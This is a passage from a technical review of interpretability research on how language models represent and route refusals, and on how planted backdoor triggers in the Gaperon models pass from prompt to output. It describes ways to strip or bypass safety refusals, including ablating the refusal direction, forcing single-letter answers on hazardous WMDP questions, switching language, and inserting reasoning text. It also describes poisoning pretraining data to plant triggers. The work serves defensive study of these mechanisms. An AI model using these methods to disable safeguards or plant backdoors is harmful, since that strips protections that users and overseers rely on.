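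The core may be smaller than those counts suggest, because lists of 1,000 features can include many that barely distinguish the two groups, and most categories used the same pool of harmless prompts. The feature labels are also questionable. An automatic annotator described one core feature as responding to malware and doxxing in the crime prompts, but to requests to translate attached media in the unsupported ones.

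### How one handle can fit many directions

Steering along different directions can have the same effect if later layers add those directions together. For example, a model might refuse whenever *x* + *y* exceeds 3, where *x* and *y* are projections onto two perpendicular directions. If a harmless request is at (0, 0), adding 4 along either direction makes the model refuse it. If a harmful request is at (2, 2), removing either component lowers the sum to 2, so the model answers. The model also refuses an incomplete request at (0, 4), but removing *x* doesn't change that.

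More generally, suppose the model refuses when the score *w·h* passes a threshold, for some fixed vector *w*. Adding α*r* raises the score by α(*w·r*). Every direction with a positive *w·r* then moves the model along the same curve, but a smaller *w·r* requires a larger α, which would explain why Gemma needed strength 60 for one direction and 30 for another. Ablation lowers the score by (*h·r*)(*w·r*), which also depends on how much of *r* is already in *h*, so it can reveal differences between directions that steering hides. The interactions between perpendicular directions show that real models are more complicated, but this linear score accounts for most of what Joad and colleagues observed.

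Many components contribute to a single refusal direction. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) ablated this direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks in four open-weight models. Ablating it from 28 to 48 per cent of the blocks before the chosen layer reproduced 88 to 101 per cent of the full effect.

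Steering may also bypass much of the normal refusal process. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two directions that turned wrong answers into refusals equally well and that the outputs alone would not have distinguished. The direction from a linear probe moved the activations towards those of ordinary refusals, while the direction from a single SAE feature produced activations dominated by the refusal's opening words.

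### What to expect when a credential is missing

None of these experiments used a model whose refusals depend on a credential, so the following predictions are inferences. Adding the general refusal direction to a restricted request with a valid key would very probably make the model refuse. That would be weak evidence about the mechanism, because almost any refusal-related direction has the same effect. Removing the direction from a restricted request without a key is a better test, but the existing evidence is mixed on whether the model would then comply.

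Some refusals persist after a single refusal direction is ablated. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals caused by a prompt telling the model to decline everything. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction controlled the refusal of harmful requests. Ablating that direction, or up to five safety directions, did little to stop the models from declining harmless questions when the prompt told them to.

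Five directions computed specifically for general refusals did not reliably control them either. Ablating these directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's text less coherent. Wang and colleagues computed them from prompts with a completed response attached, so they may reflect the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The safety directions do not have this problem, but all the ablations covered only the middle third of the layers, and later layers could have restored what was removed.

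Llama 2 behaved somewhat similarly in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. With the refusal direction removed, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6 per cent with its default one, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The same instructions had little effect on Qwen 7B, so models differ in how much an instruction can make them refuse once the direction is removed.

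A model can also represent a reason to decline almost entirely outside the refusal direction. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined how Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B represent unanswerable questions. Ten dimensions that captured this property contained at most 3.4 per cent of the squared length of the safety-refusal direction, which is small but above chance. A model might likewise represent a missing key separately from the refusal direction, even if it then refuses through the general mechanism.

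How a model was trained should affect how much its refusals depend on the safety direction. Klisura and colleagues prompted their database system without fine-tuning it, and put the permissions in the prompt. Refusing a forbidden query there resembles following an instruction, and would probably continue if the safety direction were removed. SudoLM has no such instruction. If its training reused the existing refusal mechanism, as its conventional apologies suggest, its refusals should use much of the shared core, along with some features specific to the missing key, and should weaken considerably when a researcher ablates general refusal.

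The four-cell grid can be used to test whether SudoLM reuses general refusal. Subtracting the average activation on restricted requests with the key from the average on those without it gives a direction for the missing credential. The same subtraction on ordinary requests gives a control, which is then subtracted from that direction. If SudoLM reuses general refusal, the result should partly overlap with the safety direction, perhaps about as much as the direction for professional advice, whose cosine with general safety was 0.51 in Gemma.

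## Which components turn recognition of a request into a refusal?

The refusal direction describes a model's state when it is about to refuse, but not how it got there. The model must first recognise something in the request, such as a dangerous purpose or a restricted topic. It can also recognise harm and still comply. To find where a credential acts, we therefore need to study recognition, refusal and the components that connect them.

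### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat-template tokens that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the closing tokens were missing.

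One study formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last prompt token, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them.

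The difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2 its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, yet adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests. Counting refusals therefore can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise:

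| Request | No steering | Steering with harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction reversed the model's judgement both ways. The refusal direction led to "No" in both rows, even where that was the wrong answer, which suggests that it promotes refusal-like words whatever the question. But "No" here answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. When a reader raised this, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may only elicit such words, without representing a decision to decline.

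The evidence from this test is weaker in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23 per cent at first, but none in a stricter test with random directions of the same length as a control.

The last instruction token is also an awkward place to measure harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, prompts' scores on the harm direction depended on which token ended the instruction. If most harmful examples end in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark, the direction will partly reflect punctuation. Training can also change how separate the two directions are. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple them, because jailbreak prompts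 exploit the gap between them.

### The same recognition, different answers

Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports on four models that all recognised politically sensitive questions but answered them very differently. Probe accuracy did not predict the answers even roughly. It was 93.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 94.8 per cent for GLM-4-9B, but DeepSeek-R1 produced propaganda in 78 per cent of its Chinese answers and GLM-4-9B in none.

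A single model's response can also depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused about a fifth of those asked in Chinese. The language acted much like a trigger, since it changed the behaviour while the topic stayed the same. Frank calls the learned process that connects what a model recognises to how it responds "routing".

To test whether the recognised signal affects behaviour, Frank ablated the direction for political sensitivity. This eliminated refusals, whereas ablating a sentiment, formality or random direction had little effect. In GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini combined, the share of answers that were at least partly accurate rose modestly, from 62.5 to 75 per cent, with 32 answers per condition. Qwen3-8B lost factual knowledge along with the refusals. It named the wrong event in 39 per cent of its answers, such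 as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square. Ablating the safety-refusal direction in the same model caused no such errors.

The political and safety directions were close to perpendicular in four of the five models Frank compared. In GLM-4-9B, the cosine between them reached 0.93 with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 at the same layer with a broader set. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine also appeared to be high, at 0.83, with eight pairs of safety prompts, but it fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Estimating a "restricted topic" direction in a credentialed model would need a similarly large sample.

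### Four ways to look for the connecting heads

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for the attention heads that route recognition of a request to a refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The main tests used 120 pairs of prompts per model, each matching a sensitive request with a harmless one of the same form. One pair consisted of a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

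Frank first measured how much each head's output directly favours a refusal word over the first word of an ordinary answer. In Qwen, the largest contributions came from heads near the end of the network. The head that Frank later identified as the starting point ranked only 292nd of 1,152, because a head can contribute almost nothing to the output directly and still affect it strongly through later heads.

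Frank next weakened the direction for sensitive content inside one head at a time and measured how much more likely the model became to continue a sensitive prompt with the answer it had given to the harmless one. In Qwen, head 7 of layer 22 had the largest effect.

Frank took the ten heads with the largest effects in Qwen and swapped their activations between the two prompts of each pair, which is a form of activation patching. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of the harmless prompt's answer, so that a higher ℓ means a less likely answer. For a sensitive prompt *s*, a control prompt *c* and a head *h*,

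$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

where *h* ← *c* means that the head receives its activation from the control run, and Frank averages over all pairs. Suppose ℓ is 5 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the control. If swapping in the control activation lowers the 5 to 4.8, necessity is 0.2/4, or 5 per cent.

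Frank calls a head a gate if it scores on both necessity and sufficiency, since it can help start the process as well as sustain it. A later head with necessity but little sufficiency is an amplifier, which strengthens a signal it cannot start alone.

The last test, knockout, set the gate's output to zero and measured whether later heads then contributed less to refusal.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
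|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The attention patterns in Qwen fit this account. The gate attended mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on control prompts. The amplifiers attended mostly to formatting tokens, as one would expect if they picked up a signal that an earlier head had written there.

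*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) also proposes that separate attention heads handle detection and refusal. It identifies detection heads by changing a single word in a prompt, such as "bomb", and finding the heads whose attention shifts towards that word. The refusal heads write the refusal signal while the model generates its response.

### How far the gate account holds

The effects in the table are small, and one later head in each of the three models showed the opposite effect, contributing more to refusal after the knockout. In Phi, this was the head that Frank elsewhere describes as the top amplifier. In a control on 20 pairs in Qwen, knocking out the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with an average of 3.9 per cent and a maximum of 7.7 per cent for ten random heads at similar depths.

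The necessity and sufficiency scores also measure more than refusal. Even a model with no tendency to refuse would assign a low probability to an answer about the Berlin Wall after a question about Tiananmen Square, so a head could score well just by carrying information about the topic. This matters most for Qwen, which refused only 9 of the 120 political questions by an automated count (two human raters counted 22 and 44). Its gate may have more to do with how the model handles political topics in general than with refusal.

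Frank then checked what the models wrote. In a first automated screen, Phi refused 30 of 30 harmful requests both before and after Frank ablated its gate, and 18 of 30 after an intervention on 26 heads. A later test with human raters used 33 responses per condition:

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
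| Top ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| The earlier group of 26 heads | 14 |

Intervening on ten well-chosen heads lowered refusals more than intervening on the 26 had. This is the best evidence that attention heads control refusal in Phi, but it applies to a group of heads spread over several layers and reveals little about the gate. The wider intervention on Gemma barely changed its refusals, so even group effects do not carry over to every model.

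Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. MLP blocks accounted for about 23 per cent of the direct contribution to refusal on Frank's varied prompts and about 61 per cent on prompts about a single topic. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The leading head supplied 11.7 per cent of the measured attention effect, the top ten supplied 45 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent required 67 heads. MLP blocks contributed 38 per cent of what the model wrote at the decision position.

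Siu and colleagues searched for the blocks that build the refusal direction in Phi-4-mini and kept nine MLP blocks but only two attention blocks, in layers 9 and 13. Frank's gate is also in layer 13, so two quite different methods partly agree. In Gemma-2-2B, however, Siu and colleagues found an effective refusal direction already present at the input to layer 13. Frank's gate is in that layer, so it probably responds to an existing refusal signal rather than starting one.

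### What refusal uses, and when the model writes it

A model's refusals may depend on only part of what it recognises about a request. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests in OLMo-3, restricting each patch to a few directions that represent moral content. Patching 16 directions reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced about as much of the effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, moral content accounted for more than 85 per cent of the effect on refusal, about the same share as for judgement. OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of even the most severe requests in one test, so its result is better evidence about internal signals than about behaviour.

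In some models, the step from recognition to refusal continues while the model is writing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that often complies in Hindi or Tamil with requests it would refuse in English. The harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.90 in the middle of the network, so the model recognised harm in much the same way across languages. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and grew much larger towards the final layers.

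When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass, refusal words became more likely for a few layers, but the effect vanished by the output. When they added it at every generated token, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 per cent of harmless ones. The last layer's MLP promoted refusal, while its attention block suppressed it. Halving the attention block's output recovered 54 per cent of the missing refusals with little loss of fluency, but editing individual heads had no effect.

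The reasoning text can change the decision. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B arguing that a harmless request was harmful, and the model refused in all seven cases. The opposite argument turned six of ten refusals into compliance. A measurement at the last prompt token could therefore miss the decision, because such a model may not have made it yet.

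### Forcing a one-letter answer

An ordinary instruction can prevent refusal without special training. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question twice, once with the options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and once as an open question. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version. In that version, they were about as accurate on questions they usually refused in open form as on those they never refused.

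In Llama, the refusal direction was largely inactive when the model had to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction at layer 11. It was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused, but about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. The cosine was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and about 0.34 for plainly harmful ones.

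Nearly all of Llama's refusals open with "I". This opening became less likely because of the instruction to give only a letter, not because of the options. When the prompt contained the question, the options and a sentence saying that this was a multiple-choice question, the probability of opening with "I" stayed between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. The instruction worked equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message.

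Epifantsev and colleagues then ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. This shows that the letter and the refusal compete to some extent, but most of the suppression of "I" remained.

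The positions of these heads help to explain why. They are in roughly layers 24 to 31, but the refusal direction was already weak at layer 11. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the model reads a prompt, so the instruction must also have acted in layers before the letter heads. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the corresponding heads did not restore refusal, and the cosines were too close to zero to show much.

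### Where a credential could act

A credential could act at recognition, at routing or at the output. At recognition, it would change how the model represents the request at the question's own tokens. This is possible only when the credential comes before the question, as SudoLM's key does.

If the credential acts on routing, the model would represent the question as restricted with or without the credential, but the heads and MLP blocks that connect this representation to refusal would write a weaker signal when the credential is present. Copying their activations from a run without the credential into a run with it should then restore some refusals. Zhao and colleagues found the same combination of a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal when a model answered harmful requests.

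A credential that acts at the output would let the refusal signal form in the middle layers and override it later, much as attention in Sarvam's last layer works against refusal. A researcher would then find the refusal direction strongly active partway through a run, even though the model ends up answering. A credential could also act at more than one of these points, as the letter instruction appears to.

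There is some reason to expect routing in SudoLM. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed how it represented harmfulness, and SudoLM was likewise trained to change its responses. But a safety-trained model already recognises a request for bomb-making instructions as harmful, whereas SudoLM had to learn that ordinary medical questions were restricted. It learned this from examples in which the restriction depended on the key, so it may never have formed a representation of "restricted" that was independent of the key.

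## How does a trigger travel from the prompt to the output?

Researchers at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, traced one trigger through a language model from the prompt to the first word of the output. The trigger makes the model switch languages and doesn't involve refusal, so it is harmless to study and its effect is easy to score.

The trigger belongs to the Gaperon family of French-English models. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025, *Gaperon*) planted it by scattering 25,600 altered documents for each of two target languages through a pre-training corpus of trillions of tokens. The model saw each document once. An altered document starts in English and switches to the target language after three Latin-sounding words, which are *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat* for French and *Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum* for German. In one example, an English sentence about analysing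 "large volumes" continues after the trigger with "de données à une échelle massivement parallèle".

On 1,000 new documents, the triggers switched the output language at these rates:

| Parameters | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Three Inria studies with overlapping authors examine these models' internals. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, searched all three model sizes for the attention heads involved. Kulumba and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger layer by layer in the 8B model. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to break the signal into features in the two smaller models.

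### Recognising the phrase

Lasnier and colleagues wrote ten fake triggers for each language to rule out the possibility that the model reacts to any odd piece of Latin. Each word in a fake trigger had the same number of tokens as the matching word in the real one. They then copied activations from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one. Both runs used the same English text, so any shift towards French had to come from the trigger's exact wording.

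The result depended on the layer and token they copied from. In the 8B model, information about the trigger had gathered at the trigger's last token by about layer 4 of 32, within the first 7.5 to 12.5 per cent of the network's depth. Across all the models, the range was 7.5 to 25 per cent. In the deeper 24B model, this also took only the first four to seven layers, so recognition may take a roughly fixed number of layers. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception. Information about it first appeared at an intermediate token and moved to the last one only around layer 12.

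Kulumba and colleagues place this gathering step, which they call composition, in layers 3 to 7. They corrupted the trigger with random noise and then restored the correct vector at the last position, one layer at a time. Restoring it at layer 0 did almost nothing, but recovery rose in later layers along an S-shaped curve, steepest around layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine trigger tokens, recovery was close to 100 per cent from layer 0. The information is therefore present from the start, spread over nine positions, and the early layers gather it into one. When they corrupted the trigger with common English words instead of noise, recovery was already substantial by layer 3, which fits better with the slightly earlier estimate from Lasnier and colleagues.

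The trigger's effect is spread across many attention heads. No single head among the 128 in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3 per cent of it, and the ten strongest together recovered 20 to 25 per cent. When the trigger's tokens were shuffled, all 128 heads had effects near zero.

The order of the whole words matters much less. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words, here called A, B and C, and kept the tokens inside each word in sequence:

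| Word order | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

When Kulumba and colleagues instead shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model favoured French over English on only 12 per cent of prompts, compared with 98 per cent for the intact trigger. They infer that some heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and that other heads then add the words together at the last position. If the three words contribute vectors *a*, *b* and *c*, the sum *a* + *b* + *c* is the same in any order. This account doesn't explain why the complete reversal works less well. They suggest that it moves the words out of the positions from which later heads usually read them.

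Every row of the table contains all three words, so the test cannot show whether two would be enough. A lock built this way might accept a rearranged credential or part of one. The random wrong keys in SudoLM's tests would not have revealed this.

### Crossing the middle layers

From about layer 8 onwards, the last position carries the signal towards the output, and most of the network seems not to alter it. Kulumba and colleagues patched each MLP block from a triggered run into a corrupted one, and no block between layers 5 and 30 moved the output towards French. The effects were negative, between −5 and −20 per cent, which they attribute to the mismatch between one clean component and its corrupted surroundings rather than to the blocks suppressing French.

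Layer 17 is an exception to this pattern of passive middle layers. Patching its attention output recovered 22 per cent of the effect, though with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Lasnier and colleagues, using fake triggers instead of noise, also found a head in layer 17 that stood out for both the French and the German trigger. Kulumba and colleagues also blocked attention to the trigger tokens. Blocking it only in the last layers had no effect, but the signal weakened steadily as they extended the block to earlier layers, until they reached layer 17. The last position therefore probably still receives information from the trigger tokens well after layer 7. However, switching off layer 17's attention did not reliably stop the trigger from working, and the layer's role remains unclear.

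Kulumba and colleagues describe the whole path as a bottleneck at a single position. When they used ordinary English words as the corruption, overwriting the vector at that position removed about 95 per cent of the effect at each of the three layers they tested. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens made almost no difference.

Some of this follows from the prompt design. Any signal that affects the next word has to reach the last position. In these prompts, that position also holds the last token of the trigger, so overwriting it at layer 0 deletes part of the phrase. The informative cases are the intermediate layers 5 and 15, where later heads could still read eight intact trigger tokens but did not rebuild the signal. This bottleneck at the last position is also a poor place to intervene, because the same vector carries everything else the model needs for its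 next word, and corrupting it can produce nonsense.

### A signal that language probes miss

The signal has a causal effect in the middle of the network, but Kulumba and colleagues' language probes don't detect it there. Between layers 17 and 26, they classify triggered prompts as English. The probes were trained on 30 pairs of English and French sentences and recognised ordinary French text at every layer, so they were not simply poor classifiers. Shallow nonlinear classifiers also missed the signal.

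Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal moves into a subspace orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English. If the trigger adds a vector *s* that is orthogonal to the probe's direction *w* (*w·s* = 0), the probe's score stays the same however large *s* is.

Their own check weakens this explanation. They computed a French-minus-English direction from each of the 30 sentence pairs, and the directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the directions differed so much that their average meant little. They write that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to," and they base their account of the circuit on the patching experiments instead.

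A simpler explanation may be that the probes miss the signal because they learned to identify the language of the text so far, while the trigger changes the language of the text to come. Up to the last trigger token, the text contains English and a few words of pseudo-Latin but no French, so such a probe would be correct not to predict French. In ordinary sentences, the text so far and the text to come are in the same language, so training on them could not teach the probe to distinguish the two. A better test would train the probe on English prompts that ask for a French translation.

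Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles. They took a middle-layer vector for one object in a two-object picture and copied it to the same object in a picture where it stood alone. The model then counted two objects, even though probes could decode the count only poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes were more than 90 per cent accurate, but copying the same object's vectors no longer changed the answer. The study tested only one small model on 20 pairs of pictures, but the model had no backdoor, so the mismatch can occur without a planted trigger.

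### Writing the French word

Gaperon-8B turns the signal into French mostly in its last layer. Patching the MLP block in that layer, layer 31, recovered about 63 per cent of the effect, nearly three times as much as patching layer 17's attention. Using the other kind of corruption changed the figure by at most about three percentage points.

These percentages add up to more than 100% because the components lie one after another on the same path, so a single signal can count toward several of them. The last MLP (63%), layer 17 (22%) and the ten strongest early heads (20 to 25%) already total more than 100%.

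Does the model write triggered French with the same parts it uses for any other French? Lasnier and colleagues tested this by ranking the attention heads twice. For each head they measured

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{head patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{nothing patched}),$$

where *y* is the first token of a continuation in the target language. To find trigger heads, they patched from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one. To find language heads, they used no trigger and patched from runs with a French text into runs with its English version. In both cases they inserted the head's average output over many texts, which removes the topic of any particular passage and keeps what the texts have in common.

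They then took the top ten heads from each ranking and compared them with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two lists together. If *X* heads are shared,

$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}.$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8B model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten drawn from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so chance can't explain the overlap. Mostly the same heads responded to Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the planted triggers did not create these heads.

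The shared heads also produce similar outputs. In the 8B model, the head with the most overlap is in layer 27. Its average output after the French trigger resembled its output after French text, and the same was true for German, but its French and German outputs had little in common. Across the three model sizes, the cosine similarity between trigger and text outputs for the same language ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

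Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger hijacks the model's existing language circuits. Their evidence supports this well for the later part of the path, but gives little indication of whether ordinary or special components recognise the phrase. Both rankings select heads that make a French word more likely, so they would tend to find heads that write French. The strongest heads are mostly in the upper layers, long after the early layers have recognised the phrase. Even in the upper layers, between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads.

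The effect of ablating the shared heads varied by language. Removing them made German text harder for the models to predict than removing random heads did, both with and without the trigger. For French, removing them had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models other ways to produce it. If so, a head can carry the signal without being necessary. For German, a defender who removed these heads to disable the trigger would also damage the model's ordinary German.

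### Features that detect and features that control

Patching a whole vector moves everything it contains, so to isolate smaller pieces, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of the two smaller models. They compared how often each feature was active on 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 pre-training documents without the trigger. The translation examples help distinguish features that mean "French comes next", which should also be active on them, from features for the trigger, which should not.

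They scored each feature as a detector with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of its activations that were on triggered prompts) and recall *R* (the share of triggered prompts on which it was active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A feature in layer 31 was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts (recall), but only 19 per cent of its activations were on such prompts (precision), which gives an F1 score of 0.32.

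Antoun and colleagues ran two further tests of whether features control the language switch, each on 100 English prompts. In the ablation test, they added the trigger and replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving out up to ten of the best-scoring features. They counted the result only if the full reconstruction still produced the switch at least half the time, since a poor reconstruction could stop the switch by itself. In the steering test, they left out the trigger and added one feature's direction to see whether the model changed language. They call a feature a causal handle if it passes either test.

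The clearest results came from layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders whose training data contained extra examples of the trigger:

| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Switches under steering | Largest fall under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
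| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Each entry is the best result from several autoencoders, so a row can combine results from different ones. A single autoencoder nearly matched the whole French residual row, with an F1 of 0.999 and a steering rate of 89 per cent. Ablating its selected features reduced French output from 82 to 3 per cent, and 89 per cent of the continuations were then in English.

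The residual stream and layer 15's attention and MLP outputs all contain features that identify the trigger almost perfectly, but only the residual stream features control the model's output. Layer 15's attention output contains only what that layer's attention adds, whereas the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written. If layers 3 to 7 have already written the signal to the residual stream, removing a feature from layer 15's attention output leaves that signal in place. The comparison therefore shows that layer 15's attention and MLP are not the source of the signal, but it is weaker evidence that detection and control are separate in general.

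A second autoencoder design, Matryoshka, gives clearer evidence that a feature can be excellent for detection but useless for control, even when other features in the same layer work well. For French at the same layer, it also reached an F1 of 1.00, but no feature from any of the three sources steered more than 2 per cent of prompts into French, and ablation never lowered the rate by more than 6 points.

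The opposite mismatch appears at the end of the network, where a feature can rank as influential but have little effect when steered or ablated. The layer-31 feature in the F1 example promotes common French words, and a gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92 per cent of triggered prompts. Steering with it or either of the other two candidates in that layer produced French at most 3 per cent of the time. Ablating all three raised the rate of French from 71 to 77 per cent rather than lowering it. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of an output language already determined earlier in the network.

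In their sweep over the layers, steering with French trigger features worked best at layer 22, where it switched 54 per cent of prompts. This layer is within the range where language probes detected only English. Steering with an autoencoder feature adds a fixed direction, just as ordinary steering does, so linear methods can reach the signal at that depth.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar division of roles in Gemma 2 models, which have no known backdoor. They gave each feature an input score for how well it matches the words that activate it, and an output score for how much it promotes particular words in the output. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features scored highly on both. When they amplified a feature that responds to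 the word "primary", the model eventually repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text.

Arad and colleagues' second score measures how strongly a feature promotes its own associated words, so it can miss a feature like Gaperon's French handle, which sits in the middle of the network and affects the output through later layers. In their data, middle-layer features scored low on both scores.

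In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively, then ranked its autoencoder features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. The two lists of top features overlapped by only 11 to 14 per cent. Ablating features on both lists changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating the same number of features found only on the probe's list changed about 6 per cent, and ablating random features changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features shifted the probe's score much more than the shared ones did, even though removing them left most answers unchanged.

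### The German trigger and other backdoors

The German trigger is easy to detect and suppress, but its effect is hard to reproduce. At layer 15, ablating the trigger's features cut German output from 92 per cent to zero, while steering with the same features never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German makes up less than 1 per cent of Gaperon's training text, so one direction may not be enough to make the model produce it. Kulumba and colleagues analysed only French because their German results were too noisy.

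Scarce German data cannot fully explain why the features that best mark the German trigger don't make the model produce German. In another experiment, Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without triggers, and steering with one residual feature at layer 15 produced German on 93 per cent of prompts. A single direction can evidently start German in this model.

Those features may represent something more general. In the autoencoder that gave the best French results, the same feature was the top detector for both the French and German triggers. Because it is active for both, it can't distinguish the two languages by itself. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had at least one strong detector for both triggers, while the smallest model had none in ten layers. The overlap between the top ten French and German trigger heads also grows with model size, from three heads in the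 smallest model to five and then six in larger ones.

The larger models may have learned a shared feature for "a planted phrase is present" and determine the language separately. Alternatively, the shared feature may respond to any unfamiliar string of Latin. Such a feature could still have scored close to 1, because Antoun and colleagues' comparison texts included no fake triggers. Running the autoencoders on the fake triggers from Lasnier and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations.

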